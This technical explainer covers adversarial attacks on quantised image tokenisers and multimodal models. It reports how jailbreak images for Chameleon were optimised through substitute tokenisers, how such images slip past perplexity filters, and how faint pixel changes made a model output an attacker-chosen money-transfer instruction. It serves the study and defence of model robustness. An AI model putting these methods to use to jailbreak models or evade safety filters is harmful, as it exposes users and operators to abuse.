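The digit classifier kept most of its accuracy even though the attacker could change each pixel value by 0.3 of the brightness range, compared with 2/255 for the photographs. Most pixels in the digit images are nearly black or nearly white. A pixel at 0.05 that rises by 0.3 stays below the halfway point of 0.5, so it still rounds to black. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so rounding them to a few levels destroys information that the classifier needs. Using many levels puts the boundaries so close together that a small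 change crosses one.

The attacker could change the rounded value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit image, which allows 2⁴⁷ versions of it. Chen and colleagues counted about 300²⁷⁶ versions, or roughly 10⁶⁸⁴, of the median photograph using a codebook of 300 colours.

When an image has few versions, a developer can check them all. With changes of up to 0.1, this check proved the classifier safe on 96.4% of 10,000 test digits. The proof covers every attack within the bound, including attacks that need no gradient. At 0.3, the share fell to 4.3%, mainly because most images had too many versions to check.

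Retraining the photograph classifier on images rounded to two levels raised its accuracy to 80% without an attack and 46% under attack, so rounding can help more when the model is retrained on rounded images. But for adversarially trained classifiers, rounding to eight levels raised accuracy under attack only from 45.5% to 46.8%, with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

### A codebook with two entries

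Modern image tokenisers round whole vectors instead of single pixels. An encoder network turns the image into a series of vectors, and a codebook holds a fixed list of vectors of the same length. Vector quantisation replaces each encoder vector h with the nearest codebook entry e, so its token is

q = argminₖ ‖h − eₖ‖

Suppose the codebook has two entries, e₁ = (0, 0) and e₂ = (1, 0). The boundary between their cells is the line where the first coordinate equals 0.5.

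| Encoder vector before the change | After the change | Distance moved | Token | Change in the quantised vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.30 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| (0.49, 0.20) | (0.51, 0.20) | 0.02 | 1 → 2 | 1 |

Quantisation erases the first change and makes the second 50 times larger. Whether quantisation protects the model therefore depends on how close the encoder vectors lie to a boundary and how far a small pixel change can move them.

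The straight-through estimator also works here. The attacker computes the gradient at the codebook entry, uses it as the gradient at h, and backpropagates it through the encoder to the pixels. Small steps add up until h crosses a boundary, as they do in PEZ, the text attack that rounds before every model call. With images, however, these steps change the pixels, which the attacker submits as the final input.

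### Attacking Chameleon through a substitute tokeniser

Meta's Chameleon models learn from sequences that mix image and text tokens, whereas adapter-based models pass continuous image vectors to the language model. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, which turns each image into 1,024 tokens.

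To obtain gradients, they trained small two-layer networks to imitate the tokeniser without its rounding step. They call these networks shortcuts and built two kinds:

- The embedding shortcut converts each encoder vector directly into a vector of the kind the language model receives.
- The one-hot shortcut converts it into a weight for every token, and the language model receives the weighted mixture of token embeddings.

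The embedding shortcut gives the attacker something close to a soft prompt, while the one-hot shortcut is a continuous relaxation.

The researchers optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on how strange it could look. As in GCG, the aim was to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it. They tested each image twice, first with the shortcut and then with the real tokeniser. GCG, which searched for 20 text tokens, always used real tokens.

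| Attack | With the shortcut | With real tokenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG | not applicable | 63.8% |

Rando and colleagues conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks, but they compare images that bypass quantisation with text that does not. The bypass replaces the tokeniser with another network, which an attacker who can only upload a picture cannot do. With the real tokeniser in place, the text attack GCG succeeded on 51 of the 80 requests and the better image attack on 38.

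The drop from 70% to 0% is an extreme case of discretisation error. The embedding shortcut can produce vectors that match no token, and nothing in the optimisation penalised them. The one-hot shortcut produces only mixtures of real tokens, which probably explains why more of its images remained effective after discretisation.

The 47.5% figure may understate how vulnerable Chameleon is. Athalye and colleagues found that an approximation should replace the rounding step only when computing gradients. Their attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective when they also used the approximation to run the model. The attack on Chameleon used the shortcut for both, so it never measured the loss on the tokens that the image would produce.

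The results also depended heavily on the softmax temperature of the one-hot shortcut. The shortcut normally gives almost all the weight to one token, which leaves nearly no gradient for the others. Raising the temperature spreads the weight more evenly. At a temperature of 1, no image worked under real tokenisation. The success rate was 36.0% at 4, 47.5% at 6 and 7.8% at 8. An attack's failure at a single temperature is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

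### How much computation the images saved

Rando and colleagues estimate that finding a successful image takes about a third as much computation as GCG. Both attacks needed around 100 steps. Each step of the image attack runs the model forwards and backwards once on 1,024 image tokens. If the backward pass takes three times as much computation per token as the forward pass, the total is about 400,000 units. GCG tests 512 candidates of 20 tokens at every step, for a total they put at about 1,060,000 units.

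This estimate counts only the tokens the attacker adds. GCG also has to process the request and the target opening for each candidate. If these took 40 tokens and the software cached no results, GCG would take about seven times as much computation as the image attack. But both comparisons use images that succeeded with the shortcut. Nobody has published the computation needed per success with real tokenisation, so it is unknown how much computation the image attack saves for an attacker who has to upload the picture.

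### Circuit Breakers and perplexity

The researchers also attacked a version of Chameleon protected by Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful output. The training used only text, but it protected against images optimised directly against the protected model.

| Attack | Success on the original model | Success with Circuit Breakers |
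|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| GCG | 63.8% | 10.0% |

The low success rates of the image attacks are more impressive because these attacks had the advantage of the embedding shortcut. The rates are plausibly low because the defence acts on internal activations that harmful answers share, whichever kind of input led to them. But reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers in every case in later tests by Nasr and colleagues, so the low success rates of two gradient attacks do not establish robustness. A single image optimised for 20 other requests also reached a 10.0% success rate through the embedding shortcut, higher than the images made for individual requests.

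Adversarial images were better than GCG's gibberish text at avoiding a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a sequence of tokens. GCG's text raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51 compared with an ordinary prompt, while the adversarial images lowered it by 1.14 to 1.21 compared with ordinary images. A filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts would therefore miss the images. It could also reject unusually low values, but this would work only if few ordinary images scored as low.

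The images did not work on other models. On the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, their success rate was zero, while GCG suffixes reached up to 6.3%.

### Attacks through the real tokeniser

In the later paper *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) avoided the main weakness of the Chameleon experiment. They kept the real quantisation step when running the model and used the straight-through estimator only for gradients. They also limited the attacker to faint changes.

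One of their targets was UniTok, a tokeniser whose quantised vectors can be matched to written class names. They tested it as a classifier with AutoAttack, the standard set of image attacks, on ImageNet and on Imagenette, a subset with ten easy classes. They then trained the tokeniser's encoder against attacks and tested UniTok again.

| Test images | Tokeniser | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
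|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | Original | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette | Trained at 4/255 | 99.2% | 92.1% | 75.0% |
| Imagenette | Trained at 8/255 | 97.8% | 91.5% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet | Original | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Trained at 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet | Trained at 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |

Quantisation gave the original tokeniser no measurable robustness, even on a very easy task. An attacker who could change each colour value by two levels out of 255 caused an error on every image.

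The 92.1% after training is a large improvement, but the task has only ten distinct classes. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best result at 4/255 was 25.6%, from a tokeniser trained at 12/255. The leading robust classifier on RobustBench scores 62.12% at that bound, though it had the advantage of training on the class labels.

The training method did not use labels. For each image x, the attacker looks for the small change δ that moves the encoder's vectors furthest from where the original encoder put them, and the developer adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance:

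min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ; θ) − hᵢ(x; θ₀)‖² ]

Here θ₀ is the encoder's original weights, θ is its new weights, and ε limits the change to each pixel value. The codebook and everything after it stay fixed, so the trained encoder can replace the original in any model that uses it.

The average accuracy of an image question-answering model built from UniTok and the language model LLaMA-2-7B fell from 66.9% to 10.0% under attacks at 2/255 when it used the original tokeniser. With the encoder adversarially trained at 4/255, it fell from 62.5% to 45.2%.

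Bhagwatkar and colleagues also give examples in which faint changes to an image made the model with the original tokeniser produce a caption chosen by the attacker, such as an instruction to transfer money. The examples come without a success rate, but they show that an attacker can sometimes dictate exact text through a discrete tokeniser. The same attacks failed on the corresponding examples with the trained tokeniser.

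### Changing the tokens is not enough

The label-free attack can change most of an image's tokens without changing the model's answer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues applied it to FuseLIP, a model that compares images with text and uses a tokeniser called TiTok to turn each image into 128 tokens. At 2/255, attacks that failed to change the larger FuseLIP model's answer still changed 118 tokens on average, compared with 123 for successful attacks.

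On Imagenette, the same kind of attack left the larger model with 70.5% accuracy at 2/255, while AutoAttack, which is designed to produce a wrong label, left it with 2.6%. An attacker thus has to reach particular combinations of tokens, and using a gradient from the final answer finds them much more effectively than using the distance the vectors have moved. These results also suggest that many image tokens are nearly interchangeable, whereas replacing 118 of 128 words in a paragraph would usually destroy its meaning.

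After adversarial training at 8/255 or more, the label-free attack changed no tokens at either bound. Quantisation helps here because training only has to keep each vector within its cell, and rounding removes any remaining movement. But this result covers only the attack used in training. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the larger model with the encoder trained at 8/255 still fell from 89.6% to 48.8%.

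### Evidence that discrete representations help

Other studies have found discrete representations more robust, but mostly to non-adversarial changes. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) added quantised tokens to image classifiers and tested them on seven collections of unusual images, including drawings, blurred photographs and pictures with altered textures. Replacing the continuous input with tokens raised one model's accuracy from 28.6% to 39.1% on sketches and from 10.4% to 22.2% on images repainted in the style of other pictures.

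These gains are consistent with the collapse of UniTok. Quantisation discards fine texture, which pushes a classifier to rely on shape, and it erases many changes that stay within a cell, but an attacker looks for the rare changes that cross into another cell. None of the seven collections contains images optimised against the classifier being tested. Mao and colleagues also blocked gradients from flowing through the tokens during training, so a standard gradient attack on that code would get no gradient through the tokens unless the attacker approximated it.

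In *Emergence of Machine Language*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one network to describe an image to another using 8 to 16 symbols from an alphabet of 26. On attacked images of handwritten digits, a classifier that read only the symbols was 68.17% accurate, compared with 43.75% for a classifier that used continuous features.

The black-box attack, ZOO, estimated gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in the output. This works poorly on a discrete representation because a slight change that alters no symbol leaves the output exactly the same, making the estimated gradient zero. ZOO was not adapted to this problem, so the symbols may have looked more robust only because the attack got less gradient information. The test images were also handwritten digits, the kind of image on which rounding works best.

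*Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (2023) proposes quantising image patches to defend against white-box PGD. Patches use the codebook more efficiently than single pixels, but Chen and colleagues had already argued that their objection to rounding pixels extends to patches. A convincing test of such a defence has to run the real quantiser, approximate only its gradient and target the final answer. UniTok's accuracy fell to zero in such a test.

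### What the finite vocabulary changes

TiTok's codebook has 8,192 entries, so each of its 128 tokens carries 13 bits and a whole image carries at most 1,664, about as much as 107 text tokens. Before tokenisation, an attacker who can change each value of a 256×256 colour image by up to two levels in either direction has about 457,000 bits of choice. The tokeniser removes more than 99% of those bits, but attacks still reduced FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette from 93.6% to 2.6%. A model with a small set of possible inputs can be vulnerable if enough of the inputs within the attacker's reach cause errors.

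The search also stayed easy, even though the model received only whole tokens. This is probably because developers train an image tokeniser's encoder and codebook together using straight-through gradients, which makes these gradients informative for the finished tokeniser. Language models' token embeddings are not trained this way, which may be why PEZ, which relies on the same gradient approximation, does poorly as a jailbreak attack.

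Chameleon lies between these cases. Its language model looks up a separate embedding for each image token, so a gradient at that embedding does not directly give a direction in which to move the encoder's vector. The attacker has to learn a mapping between the two, and the attack became much less successful when the real tokeniser was restored.

Quantising a continuous image into discrete tokens therefore removes exact gradients and any change too small to move a vector out of its cell, but an attacker can often approximate the gradients and push vectors across cell boundaries. Quantisation makes attacks much harder only if the approximation is poor, and it makes the model robust only if the encoder keeps its vectors away from boundaries that are harmful to cross. Adversarial training, but not quantisation alone, improved the encoder in this respect.
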